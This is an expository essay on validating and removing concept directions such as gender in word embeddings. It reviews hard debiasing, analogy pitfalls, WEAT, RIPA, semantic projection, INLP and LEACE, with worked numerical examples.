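Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowdworkers judge whether each occupation in a list was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the occupations' projections onto *she* − *he* was 0.51, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers call this correlation strong, but "moderate" seems fairer, since it leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ranks unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, because ten answers give only a coarse rating.

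The correlation of 0.51 supports using the direction to measure associations that people recognise as stereotypes, but not to measure gender alone. *Nurse* and *architect* are gender-neutral by definition, so a direction for gender alone would give both a score near zero, and the correlation would disappear. Anyone using ratings as a check should therefore decide beforehand which ratings the direction should and should not match.

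A direction can also correlate with ratings of a concept it doesn't measure. For example, people who seem kind usually also seem pleasant, so a direction that measured pleasantness would still correlate with ratings of kindness. Collecting pleasantness ratings for the same words would help show which of the two the direction measures.

### Trying another embedding

Bolukbasi and colleagues also projected the occupations onto *she* − *he* in GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those from word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The corpus and the algorithm both differed, so neither alone can be responsible for the pattern.

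Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared a wider range of sources, including children's and adults' conversations, books, films and television. They found consistent gender stereotypes across these sources for more than 600 personality traits and more than 300 occupations.

Agreement between two embeddings is easier to get than agreement with people, and it is weaker evidence that the direction measures the concept. Two embeddings of English text can share confounds, such as the effect of word frequency. The 2016 comparison also used *she* and *he* in both embeddings, so if *she* − *he* measures something besides gender in one, it probably does in the other.

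### Changing the pairs

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions with each of the ten gender pairs separately and recorded whether each profession came out female or male. They measured agreement between the pairs by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.45 for ordinary projections, and all ten pairs agreed on only about a quarter of the professions.

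Results also depend on the form of the word. With *she*–*he*, *surgeon* scored as male but *surgeons* scored as female. Capitalising the pair also changed many results. The agreement between *gal*–*guy* and *Gal*–*Guy* was only 0.03, perhaps because the capitalised words are also first names.

Much of this follows from geometry. If a word's vector is equally likely to point in any direction, two concept directions at an angle θ put the word on opposite sides of zero with probability θ/180°. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.5 between the differences of the ten pairs, which corresponds to an angle of 60°. At that angle, a third of such words would switch sides, giving a kappa of about 0.33. The kappa for the professions was slightly higher.

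Words with scores near zero switch sides most easily, and their sign means little. But the sizes of the scores also changed. In 69% of cases, changing the pair moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation of the general vocabulary's scores. For random vectors scored on two directions 60 degrees apart, this would happen about 32% of the time. Professions are evidently more sensitive to the choice of pair than expected from the angle alone.

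Zhang and colleagues also tested words whose gender is known or widely assumed. For 26 animal words such as *hen* and *rooster*, the average kappa between the predicted and the correct gender was 0.42. For 58 words based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of traits considered desirable for women or men, it was 0.17. On the traits, the pair *mother*–*father* scored highest, at 0.45, while *woman*–*man* scored 0.07, close to chance. The result for traits is weaker evidence against the method than the result for animals, because news articles may not reflect a list of ideals from 1974.

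This is a strong argument against relying on the score from one pair, but a weaker one against combining ten pairs, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. In the simple model used earlier, where the part shared by all pairs and the part peculiar to each are equally long, two directions built from ten separate pairs each would have a cosine of 0.91. About 14% of random words would then switch sides, compared with 33% for directions built from one pair each. A useful version of the check splits the pairs into two halves, builds a direction from each, and correlates the two sets of scores.

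Changing the pairs cannot reveal a confound that all of them share, but building a direction for the suspected confound can. Bolukbasi and colleagues give an example with *softball* − *football*, which ought to be about sport. The occupations nearest the *softball* end included not only *pitcher* but also *bookkeeper*, *receptionist* and *waitress*. To find out how much of the similarity between two words w and v comes from gender, they removed the gender component from both vectors, which leaves w⊥ and v⊥, and computed

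β(w, v) = [w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)] / (w · v)

Removing the gender component reduced the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* by 67%, but increased the similarity between *pitcher* and *softball* by 1%. So *receptionist* is near *softball* mostly because of gender, while *pitcher* is near it because of sport.

### Analogies as evidence

The most famous evidence that *she* − *he* captures stereotypes comes from analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated pairs of words (x, y) that fit "she is to x as he is to y" by giving each pair the score

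cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

For unit vectors, the condition means that x and y have a cosine of at least 0.5. This keeps the generator from pairing unrelated words whose difference happens to align with the concept direction.

Ten crowdworkers judged each of the top 150 analogies. Seventy-two analogies, such as *queen*–*king* and *convent*–*monastery*, got at least five votes as gender-appropriate, and 29, such as *sewing*–*carpentry* and *nurse*–*surgeon*, got at least five as stereotypes. The direction therefore finds gendered pairs, but it also finds at least 49 pairs that did not get five votes in either category.

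The analogy in the paper's title, from *computer programmer* to *homemaker*, came from the standard solver instead. For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to d", this solver looks for the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, computer programmer) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, woman)

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, point out that analogy solvers usually can't return a word from the question, which makes the fair answer impossible. If the embedding treated women and men alike, the best answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to" would be *doctor*, but the ban excludes it. When they lifted the ban, the answer changed from *gynecologist* to *doctor*. With *he* and *she* in place of *man* and *woman*, it changed from *nurse* to *doctor*. When the question was about *computer programmer* instead, the answer changed from *homemaker* to *computer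 programmer*.

With the ban, the solver always finds a difference, but lifting the ban does not show that the embedding is unbiased, because the solver then misses real differences. Without the ban, its accuracy on the usual analogy test fell from 71% to 21%, and it answered that man is to king as woman is to *king*, although the embedding certainly distinguishes kings from queens. The answer *doctor* is therefore no better evidence of equal treatment than the answer *king*.

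The 2016 generator has the same limitation, because x − y is zero when the two words are the same. Its answers also depend on its settings. Nissim and colleagues used its formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with the original vocabulary of 50,000 words. The answer was *doctors* when they set the maximum distance to 0.8, *nurse* at 0.9, *midwife* at 1.0 and *woman* at 1.2. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, it was *gynecologist* every time.

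People can also choose the answers they expect. In a 2019 paper on racial bias, Manzini and colleagues reported that *black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to *police*. They had accidentally entered the question in reverse, so *police* was an answer for *black*. They later corrected the error, but it shows how easy it is to find a striking analogy by reading down a list of candidates. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce a later set of examples, one of the reported answers ranked lower than 7,000th on average.

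### Programmer and homemaker

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the *homemaker* example is not due to gender bias at all. The vectors for *man* and *woman* have a cosine of 0.77, so subtracting one and adding the other barely moves the vector for *computer programmer*. The answer must therefore be a word similar to *computer programmer*, and *homemaker* is fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.50, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words.

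They support this with analogies that have nothing to do with gender. For example, the solver completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with *apples*. They built analogies of this form from 550 word pairs in a standard test, and the solver returned the second word of the pair 22% of the time overall and 76% for one set of plurals. A correct analogy is therefore weak evidence that the two words differ in gender.

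But similarity can't fully explain why the answer was *homemaker*. For unit vectors, the solver's score is

d · (computer programmer) + d · (woman − man)

and *homemaker* gets only 0.50 from the first part. Words such as *programmer* or *software engineer* presumably get more. If so, *homemaker* can only have beaten them through the second part, its projection onto *woman* − *man*. *Homemaker* was also the most female of all the occupations on *she* − *he*. So the analogy does reflect a gender association of *homemaker*, but it doesn't show that the embedding treats *homemaker* as the female counterpart of *computer programmer*.

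The 2016 generator considers pairs of words x and y that are at most 1 apart, and ranks them by how well x − y lines up with *she* − *he*. Zhang and colleagues also say that it simply returns similar words, but they base this on the mistaken claim that it requires a distance of exactly 1.

The problems with analogies do not affect the occupation ratings. Projecting *nurse* onto *she* − *he* involves no search, banned words or maximum distance, and the result could have been zero. Employment figures provide similar evidence. Princeton researchers found that an occupation's association with female or male words closely tracked the share of women and men in it, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly.

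### The Word Embedding Association Test

Those researchers were Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017 in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. For example, X and Y might be flowers and insects, and A and B pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets the score

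s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size for the two sets is

d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

A permutation test then regroups the target words and counts how often the difference is larger than the original one.

For flowers and insects, Caliskan and colleagues got an effect size of 1.50, while an earlier experiment with 32 people had given 1.35. The earlier experiment divided by the spread of reaction times, and Caliskan and colleagues divided by the spread of scores among words, so the two effect sizes are less comparable than they look.

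WEAT may look like an alternative to a concept direction, but it contains one. In *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) show that, for a unit vector w,

s(w) = w · (ā − b̄)

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the unit vectors in A and B. So s(w) is a projection onto a mean difference that nobody has rescaled to length 1. The highest possible score is the length of ā − b̄, which varies between embeddings, so the same score can mean different things in two models.

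The effect size always lies between −2 and 2, but it measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strong the association is. If every word in X scores 0.01 and every word in Y scores −0.01, the effect size is 2, the maximum. If the words in X score 0.3 and 0.1 and those in Y score −0.1 and −0.3, it is only 1.79, although the associations are much stronger. Schröder and colleagues point out that the effect size can also be zero when every word is strongly associated with one side or the other, if X and Y contain the same mixture.

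With a single word in each target set, the effect size can only be 2 or −2, whatever the words are. It is the difference between the two words' scores divided by their standard deviation, which is always half the size of that difference. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) uses this to get contradictory results about *door* and *curtain*. *Door* is more male than *curtain* if the attribute words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female if they are *man* and *woman*. Both results have a p-value of 0, but this is weak evidence, because there are only two ways to assign two words to two sets and so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5.

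Longer lists make such accidents less likely, but *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) warns that published studies usually use short lists, and that many include no neutral words for comparison.

### Unequal frequencies and the relational inner product

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that WEAT can find a bias where there is none if the attribute words differ in frequency. Take one attribute word on each side, x and y, and a word w that is unbiased in the sense that w · x = w · y. WEAT divides each inner product by the lengths of the vectors, which gives

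s(w) = (w · x / ‖w‖) · (1/‖x‖ − 1/‖y‖)

If w · x and w · y are equal but not zero, the difference between the cosines is zero only if x and y are equally long. Earlier work found that the squared length of a word vector is roughly a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency, so x and y are equally long only if they are about equally common. For example, if w · x and w · y are both 6, and the lengths of w, x and y are 3, 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4. The WEAT score is then 0.1, an association with x.

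The proof assumes that the embedding fits the word counts perfectly, and that equal inner products are the right definition of unbiased. The second assumption comes from the theory of how skip-gram and GloVe work, but someone who thinks cosine is the right measure of similarity could reject it. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the problem often goes unnoticed for gender, because words such as *man* and *woman* are about equally common. This may not be true of pleasant and unpleasant words.

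Their alternative is the relational inner product association, or RIPA:

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

The method subtracts before dividing, so it gives zero whenever w · x = w · y, regardless of the lengths of x and y. It does not normalize w. For several pairs, it uses their top principal component instead of the single difference.

In theory, RIPA is proportional to log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)] for skip-gram vectors, so we can compute each word's expected score from the corpus. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for vectors trained on Wikipedia. For 200 neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was about the same in the corpus (0.125) as in the embedding (0.119). For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 in the corpus to 0.450 in the embedding. The score for *nurse* went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female.

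The corpus values depend on estimated constants, but the same constants apply to every word, so errors in them can't easily explain why only some groups of words became more gendered. The likely reason is that the embedding places words close together if they share many contexts, even if they seldom occur together. A direction can therefore separate words correctly and still exaggerate how strongly the text associates them with gender.

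Ethayarajh and colleagues expected RIPA to give similar results for word pairs with roughly the same difference vector, and wrote that replacing *man*–*woman* with *king*–*queen* should hardly matter. When Zhang and colleagues made this change, 91 of the 320 professions switched between leaning male and leaning female. They also found that RIPA and the ordinary projection usually agreed when both used the same pair, with an average kappa of 0.83, so the choice of pair seems to matter more than the choice of formula.

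### Size, danger and other scales

Gender could be an unusually easy case because pronouns are so common. Grand and colleagues tested a method they call semantic projection on 17 properties, including size, danger, speed, cost and intelligence, across nine categories such as animals, sports, cities and professions. For danger, one pole was *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening*, and the other was *safe*, *harmless* and *calm*. Dolphins and alligators should score similarly on size but very differently on danger.

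For each of 52 combinations of category and property, 25 people rated the items on a scale from 0 to 100. The median correlation between the ratings and the projections in GloVe was 0.47. The correlation was highest for first names rated by gender, at 0.94, and lowest for cities rated by cost, at −0.15, where the direction was useless. Ratings from two halves of the raters typically correlated at 0.94, so disagreement among raters was not the main reason for the low correlations.

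The results did not depend only on obvious extremes such as whales and mice. When Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extreme items, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47 in the 32 tests where the match was statistically significant. The choice of embedding mattered more than the 2016 comparison might suggest, since the median correlation was 0.41 with FastText and 0.33 with word2vec.

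They also tested whether subtracting the opposite is necessary. When they projected the items onto only one pole, such as the average of *large*, *big* and *huge*, the median correlation dropped to 0.06. This is good evidence that most of the information about the property is in the difference between the opposites, not in either word's own vector.

A direction can work for one category of words and fail for another. The danger and gender directions worked for every category on which Grand and colleagues tried them, but the intelligence direction worked only for some. The check therefore has to use the kind of words that the direction will later score, since good results for animals, for example, are little reason to trust a direction on cities.

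### Correcting a direction with ratings

If a direction fails the comparison with human ratings, the ratings can help to repair it. Erk and Apidianaki look for a direction f that predicts the ratings but stays close to the direction d from the word pairs. If yᵢ is the rating of word wᵢ, they minimise

α · Σ (wᵢ · f − c·yᵢ − b)² + (1 − α) · (1 − cos(d, f))

The procedure also fits the constants c and b to account for the scale of the ratings, and α sets how much weight the ratings get. The best version also treats the words in the pairs as rated examples with extreme scores.

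The researchers used data from Grand and colleagues to measure how often the direction put two items in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. At least one item in each comparison had not been used to build the direction. With GloVe, the average rose from 64% for the word pairs alone to 80% for the combination. A crude rule, ranking the items by word frequency, gave 58%, so the directions built from word pairs alone were often not much better.

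| Items and property | Word pairs alone | Pairs and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| US states by cost | 46% | 83% |
| Animals by intelligence | 48% | 79% |
| Clothing by wealth | 62% | 82% |
| Animals by danger | 70% | 84% |
| Professions by gender | 85% | 86% |
| First names by gender | 87% | 87% |

Adding ratings raised accuracy by an average of 27 percentage points in the fifth of cases where it started lowest, and by less than 2 points in the fifth where it started highest. For formality and complexity, where the word pairs alone already reached 73% and 74%, adding ratings made the GloVe results slightly worse.

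Ratings alone were nearly useless, with an accuracy of 54%. Most categories have 50 items or fewer and the vectors have 300 dimensions, so many directions match the ratings perfectly but predict nothing. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by assigning the ratings to the wrong words and still getting a perfect fit. The word pairs are needed to choose among these directions.

Individual errors show what the pairs get wrong. In one test on 13 animals, the size direction ranked *ant* third largest, just below *whale*. It greatly overestimated the size of *mammoth*, perhaps because the word is also an adjective meaning "huge".

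Erk and Apidianaki fitted a separate direction for each combination of category and property. The corrected direction for the size of animals may therefore reflect something about animals instead of size in general, and its accuracy on animals does not guarantee that it would work on cities. Researchers also can't check a direction against the same ratings they used to fit it, so they have to set some ratings aside from the start.

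## Removing the direction and finding what remains

A direction can pass every check so far and still capture only part of the concept. Those checks test whether scores along the direction follow the concept, but the concept may also show up elsewhere in the space. To find out, researchers subtract each word vector's component along the direction and look for the concept in what is left.

### Neutralize and equalize

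Bolukbasi and colleagues removed their gender direction g by a procedure they call hard debiasing, which has two steps. The first, neutralize, applies to words that should have nothing to do with gender, such as *nurse*. It subtracts the part of the vector that lies along g and rescales the rest to length 1:

w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

In two dimensions, with gender as the first axis, g is (1, 0). Removing the gender component from a neutral word at (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling that to length 1 gives (0, 1).

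Someone has to decide which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to list 218 gender-specific words, then trained a linear classifier to find more. This gave them 6,449 gender-specific words in a vocabulary of three million, and they neutralized the rest.

The second step, equalize, applies to pairs such as *male*–*female*, which should keep their gender but differ in nothing else. Let μ be the midpoint of the pair, and write w_g = (w · g) g and μ_g = (μ · g) g for the parts along g. With ν = μ − μ_g, each word of the pair becomes

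w_new = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖

Suppose *male* is (0.1, 0.995) and *female* is (0.4, 0.917), where the first entry is the position on the gender axis and positive numbers are on the female side. The midpoint is (0.25, 0.956), and removing its gender component gives ν = (0, 0.956). To bring each word back to length 1, the first entry must be 0.294 or −0.294. *Male* lies below the midpoint on the gender axis, so it becomes (−0.294, 0.956), and *female* becomes (0.294, 0.956).

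Subtracting μ_g matters here because both words start on the female side, as they do in the Google News vectors. Without the subtraction, both would end up at the same point, (0.294, 0.956).

The neutral word (0, 1) now has an inner product of 0.956 with both *male* and *female*. Every neutral word has equal inner products with the two words of any equalized pair, because the pair differs only along g, where neutral words have a component of zero. *Babysit*, for example, ends up equally close to *grandmother* and *grandfather*.

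Equalizing never brings the two words of a pair closer together, however. For unit vectors, a little algebra gives

new squared distance = old squared distance + 4(μ · g)²

In the example, equalizing increases the distance between *male* and *female* from 0.31 to 0.59 and converts their other differences into a difference along the gender axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that equalizing erases useful distinctions, such as the legal sense that only *grandfather* has. They offer a softer version that preserves more of the original geometry, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

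### Direct and indirect bias

To measure how much gender the neutral words contain, Bolukbasi and colleagues define direct bias as an average over the set N of neutral words:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) · Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any overlap with g counts fully, and at c = 1, the overlap counts in proportion to its size. With c = 1, the direct bias for 327 occupations was 0.08 before removal.

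That is small, since a random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.046, and a word with a cosine of 0.08 has less than 1% of its squared length along g. The match with human ratings showed that occupations clearly lean one way or the other, but gender as g measures it is a small part of what their vectors contain.

Neutralizing makes the direct bias of these words zero by construction, so success has to be measured another way. Crowdworkers judged 19% of the top 150 *she*–*he* analogies to be stereotypes before hard debiasing and 6% after. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from *nurse* to *physician*. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

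Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that comes from gender. In the earlier example, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*. After hard debiasing, *receptionist* and *waitress* dropped out of the five occupations nearest the *softball* end of the *softball* − *football* direction, and *infielder* and *major leaguer* entered. *Bookkeeper* stayed in the top five.

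The 67% figure depends on g, because the formula measures gender only along that direction. If *bookkeeper* is near *softball* because of gendered patterns that g misses, the percentage leaves them out. A low percentage therefore can't rule out indirect bias.

### What Gonen and Goldberg found

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender information that remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. They took the published hard-debiased vectors, left out words that are gendered by definition, and labelled the rest by their original projection onto *he* − *she*. They then tested whether the labels could be recovered from the debiased vectors.

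In one test, they took the 500 most female and 500 most male words and had a standard program sort them into two clusters without the labels. In another, they used 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words to train a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, then tested it on the other 4,000. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's original bias.

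They ran the same tests on a version of GloVe that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had trained to store gender in its last column, which users can drop. They compared it with ordinary GloVe trained on the same text.

| Test | Hard debiasing, before | After | Gender-neutral GloVe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the old labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers the old labels | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
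| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. The classifier made six times as many errors on the hard-debiased vectors as on the originals, so removal had an effect, but most of the old labels were still easy to recover. *Nurse* was no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it was still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*.

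Some of what remained may reflect differences in topic rather than stereotypes. The most female words included *petite*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male ones included *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*. A clustering program would probably separate words about clothing and the body from words about sport even in a text with no gender stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues also wanted to keep associations within such topics. The 92.5% figure therefore does not measure how much prejudice survived.

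Whether words cluster because of topic or stereotype matters less, though, for Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry. They imagine a program that screens job applications and learns from past decisions to prefer some male-associated words. If those words still cluster with other male-associated words, the program can extend its preference to the others without access to the gender direction, and the effect on rejected applicants is the same whatever caused the cluster.

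### Why one line is not enough

An invented example in three dimensions shows how gender labels can still be recovered after neutralizing. The first axis is gender, and the second runs from care work to ships and armies. *Nurse* is (0.3, 0.4, 0.866) and *captain* is (−0.3, −0.4, 0.866). Neutralizing sets the gender component to zero and rescales each vector to length 1, which gives (0, 0.419, 0.908) and (0, −0.419, 0.908). If care work goes with women in the text, the second axis still sorts words by their old gender label, and rescaling has slightly increased the difference between the two words on that axis.

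The similarities between words also stay much the same. If two unit vectors each have a projection of 0.08 onto g, removing those projections lowers their inner product by 0.08², or 0.0064. For two strongly gendered words with projections of 0.3, the loss is still only 0.09, and a cosine of 0.5 between them becomes 0.45 after rescaling. Words that were neighbours therefore mostly remain neighbours, so the clusters they form mostly remain too.

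A direction can thus measure a concept well even when other parts of the embedding also encode it. We can measure a word's gender association from g if the word's position along g correlates with that association, but deleting g removes gender only if nothing in the rest of the embedding correlates with it. Gonen and Goldberg likewise write that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

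*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in BERT, where dropping the single most informative dimension hardly lowered the accuracy of a gender classifier. Dropping a dimension removes just one column of the table, so it is a weaker test than removing a direction, which can combine all the columns.

### Removing every pair difference

One reply is that Bolukbasi and colleagues removed too little. They deleted only the top principal component of ten pair differences and left the other components in place. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that removing the full span of the differences, which is every direction you can get by combining them, removes bias in a precise sense.

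They start from the table M of word associations that the embedding approximates. For skip-gram, an entry M(w, x) is the PMI of w and x minus a constant. They call a word w unbiased with respect to the pair (x, y) if M(w, x) = M(w, y). If the embedding fits the table perfectly, the entry M(w, x) equals w · x_c, where x_c is the neighbour vector of x. They also use a lemma by which, under perfect fit, every neighbour vector is the same multiple λ of the corresponding word vector. Then

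M(w, x) − M(w, y) = w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y)

Subtracting w's projection onto the span from w makes w · (x − y) zero for every pair in the list, so the two table entries become equal. Training on a corpus without those differences would have given the same result.

The theorem requires vectors in their original lengths, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled theirs, and a perfect fit, which real embeddings lack. Ethayarajh and colleagues also state the lemma for pairs that share one difference vector, but real gender pairs don't share one. The theorem also covers only the listed pairs, so a word may be unbiased between *man* and *woman* and still be more strongly associated with *policewoman* than with *policeman*. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still find clusters.

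I think even a perfect list of pairs would not remove the clusters, because the definition of "unbiased" doesn't restrict how close *nurse* is to *receptionist*.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed the full span of the ten gender pairs from GloVe vectors, then trained a linear classifier to recover the old labels. It was still right 80.7% of the time. When they instead removed ten directions learned from labelled words, accuracy fell to 54.4%. The ten pairs evidently miss many of the patterns that go with gender, even when all of their differences are used rather than one component.

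Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removed the principal components of the pair differences one after another from GloVe, word2vec and FastText. The first component held about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. These percentages measure variation among the pair differences, not how much gender information the components hold. The later components may mostly contain differences specific to individual pairs.

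Removing the first component reduced direct bias to near zero. Kresin and colleagues take this as evidence that direct bias lies almost entirely on one line, but the evidence is weak. If the scores use the first component as the gender direction, removing it makes them zero for any set of vectors. The WEAT results are more informative because WEAT doesn't use that component. WEAT scores fell more slowly, sometimes rose again as more components were removed, and behaved differently in each embedding.

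Each further removal also moved the vectors further from where they started, which again follows from the arithmetic. But the words' nearest neighbours increasingly changed too, so removing extra components damaged the embedding without reliably reducing the associations that WEAT measures.

Wang and colleagues had more success with their frequency-related component, which doesn't come from the pair differences. They found it by deleting each of the top principal components of 1,000 gendered words in turn before hard debiasing. Deleting the second one made the old clusters much harder to recover. Because they chose the component by its effect on this test, better evidence comes from a different task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to. On one set of sentences, a program using the original embeddings scored 29.0 points higher when the pronoun fitted the stereotype than when it didn't. The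 gap fell to 19.7 points with hard debiasing alone and to 7.7 when they deleted the component first.

### Is the subspace curved?

Gender might also lie along a curve, which no straight line or flat subspace can capture. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested this in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* using kernel PCA. This method maps the word vectors into a much larger space, where straight lines can correspond to curves in the original one. In that larger space, they found the top components of the gender pairs and removed them.

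Nonlinear removal worked no better than linear removal. With word2vec, a classifier recovered the old gender labels 97.4% of the time before removal, 70.2% after linear removal and 71.5% to 72.0% after three kinds of nonlinear removal. With GloVe, accuracy was 75.7% after linear removal, within half a percentage point of that after two of the nonlinear kinds, and 91.4% after the third. WEAT and the neighbour test gave similar results.

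Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, but their results support only the narrower claim that these particular curves offer no advantage over a line. Both methods learn from the same few pairs, and the labels can still be predicted well above chance after either one, so they may miss the same things. Vargas and Cotterell caution that some other nonlinear method might work better.

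### Removing everything a linear classifier can read

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the target. Instead of asking which direction the pairs define, they labelled thousands of words as male, female or neutral and tried to make the labels unreadable. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction or directions that the classifier uses.
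3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does better than guessing.

The labels again came from the projection onto *he* − *she*, so a linear classifier could separate male from female words perfectly at the start. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, and the clusters' overlap with the labels had fallen from 100% to 0.31%. But the neighbour correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time.

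Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, averaged the vectors in each labelled group and removed the difference between the averages. For two groups this takes one projection, where INLP needed 10 to 15 to reach about the same result. INLP's classifiers depend mostly on words near the boundary between the groups, so each round can leave much of the overall difference in place. Ravfogel and colleagues' inference that dozens to hundreds of directions carry gender therefore doesn't hold for what a linear classifier can read. The neural network did slightly worse after the single projection than after INLP, at 81.6%, and the words' neighbourhoods were more stable.

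INLP also seemed to improve the embedding, because its word similarities matched human ratings better afterwards. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to their own method, so removing gender did not cause it.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that if two groups of vectors have the same mean, no linear classifier can beat one that gives every vector the same score. A linear classifier gives each vector a score v · x + b, so a group's average score is the score of its mean. For the usual convex losses, the average loss in a group is at least the loss at its average score. When the means are equal, giving every vector the score of that mean therefore does at least as well as the original classifier. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that the means must be equal if no linear classifier can beat a constant score.

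This explains what went wrong in 2016. Deleting g makes the groups' means equal only if the difference between them lies entirely along g. The pairs gave a direction that separates *she* from *he*, but the average female-associated word differs from the average male-associated one in many other ways.

The method that the paper introduces, also called LEACE, makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, let Δ be the difference between their means, x̄ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Then

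x_new = x − [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄) / (Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ)] Δ

Suppose the overall mean is zero, the groups differ only in the first entry, and both entries have variance 1 and covariance 0.5. An ordinary projection turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). LEACE turns it into (0.5, 1), because it keeps the part of the first entry that is predictable from the second. That part can't reveal the group, since the second entry has the same average in both groups.

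LEACE makes a much smaller edit than INLP when a concept has many categories. LEACE erased 18 parts of speech from BERT's hidden states by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and the parts of speech could still be partly recovered.

### What else disappears

Removing a concept can also remove useful information. Ravfogel and colleagues used BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies. After INLP removed gender, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical gap between its accuracy for men and for women in the same profession fell by about half. In a similar experiment with LEACE, accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

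Removing a concept lowers accuracy more when the concept is correlated with the task. Ravfogel and colleagues also removed race from a program that judged the sentiment of tweets. When both racial groups of writers were equally common among happy and sad tweets, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

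He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Their argument is easy to follow with a set of biographies of nurses and surgeons. Suppose that after removal, women and men have the same mean vector within each profession, m_n for nurses and m_s for surgeons. If a share p of the women and a share q of the men are nurses, the overall means of women and men differ by

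(p − q)(m_n − m_s)

This must be zero for gender to be unreadable across the whole set. If p and q differ, then m_n must equal m_s, and no linear classifier can distinguish nurses from surgeons. So when p and q differ, removing gender across the whole set either leaves it readable within a profession or destroys the linear difference between the professions.

He and colleagues confirmed the first outcome with chest X-rays. After they used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube from the image vectors, they could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. Word vectors have the same problem whenever concepts overlap. For example, if kind words are mostly pleasant, we can't expect kindness to stay intact after removing all linear traces of pleasantness.

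Removing information from a vector is sometimes useful. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about which language a document was written in, which made it easier to find summaries of the same Swiss court case in other languages.

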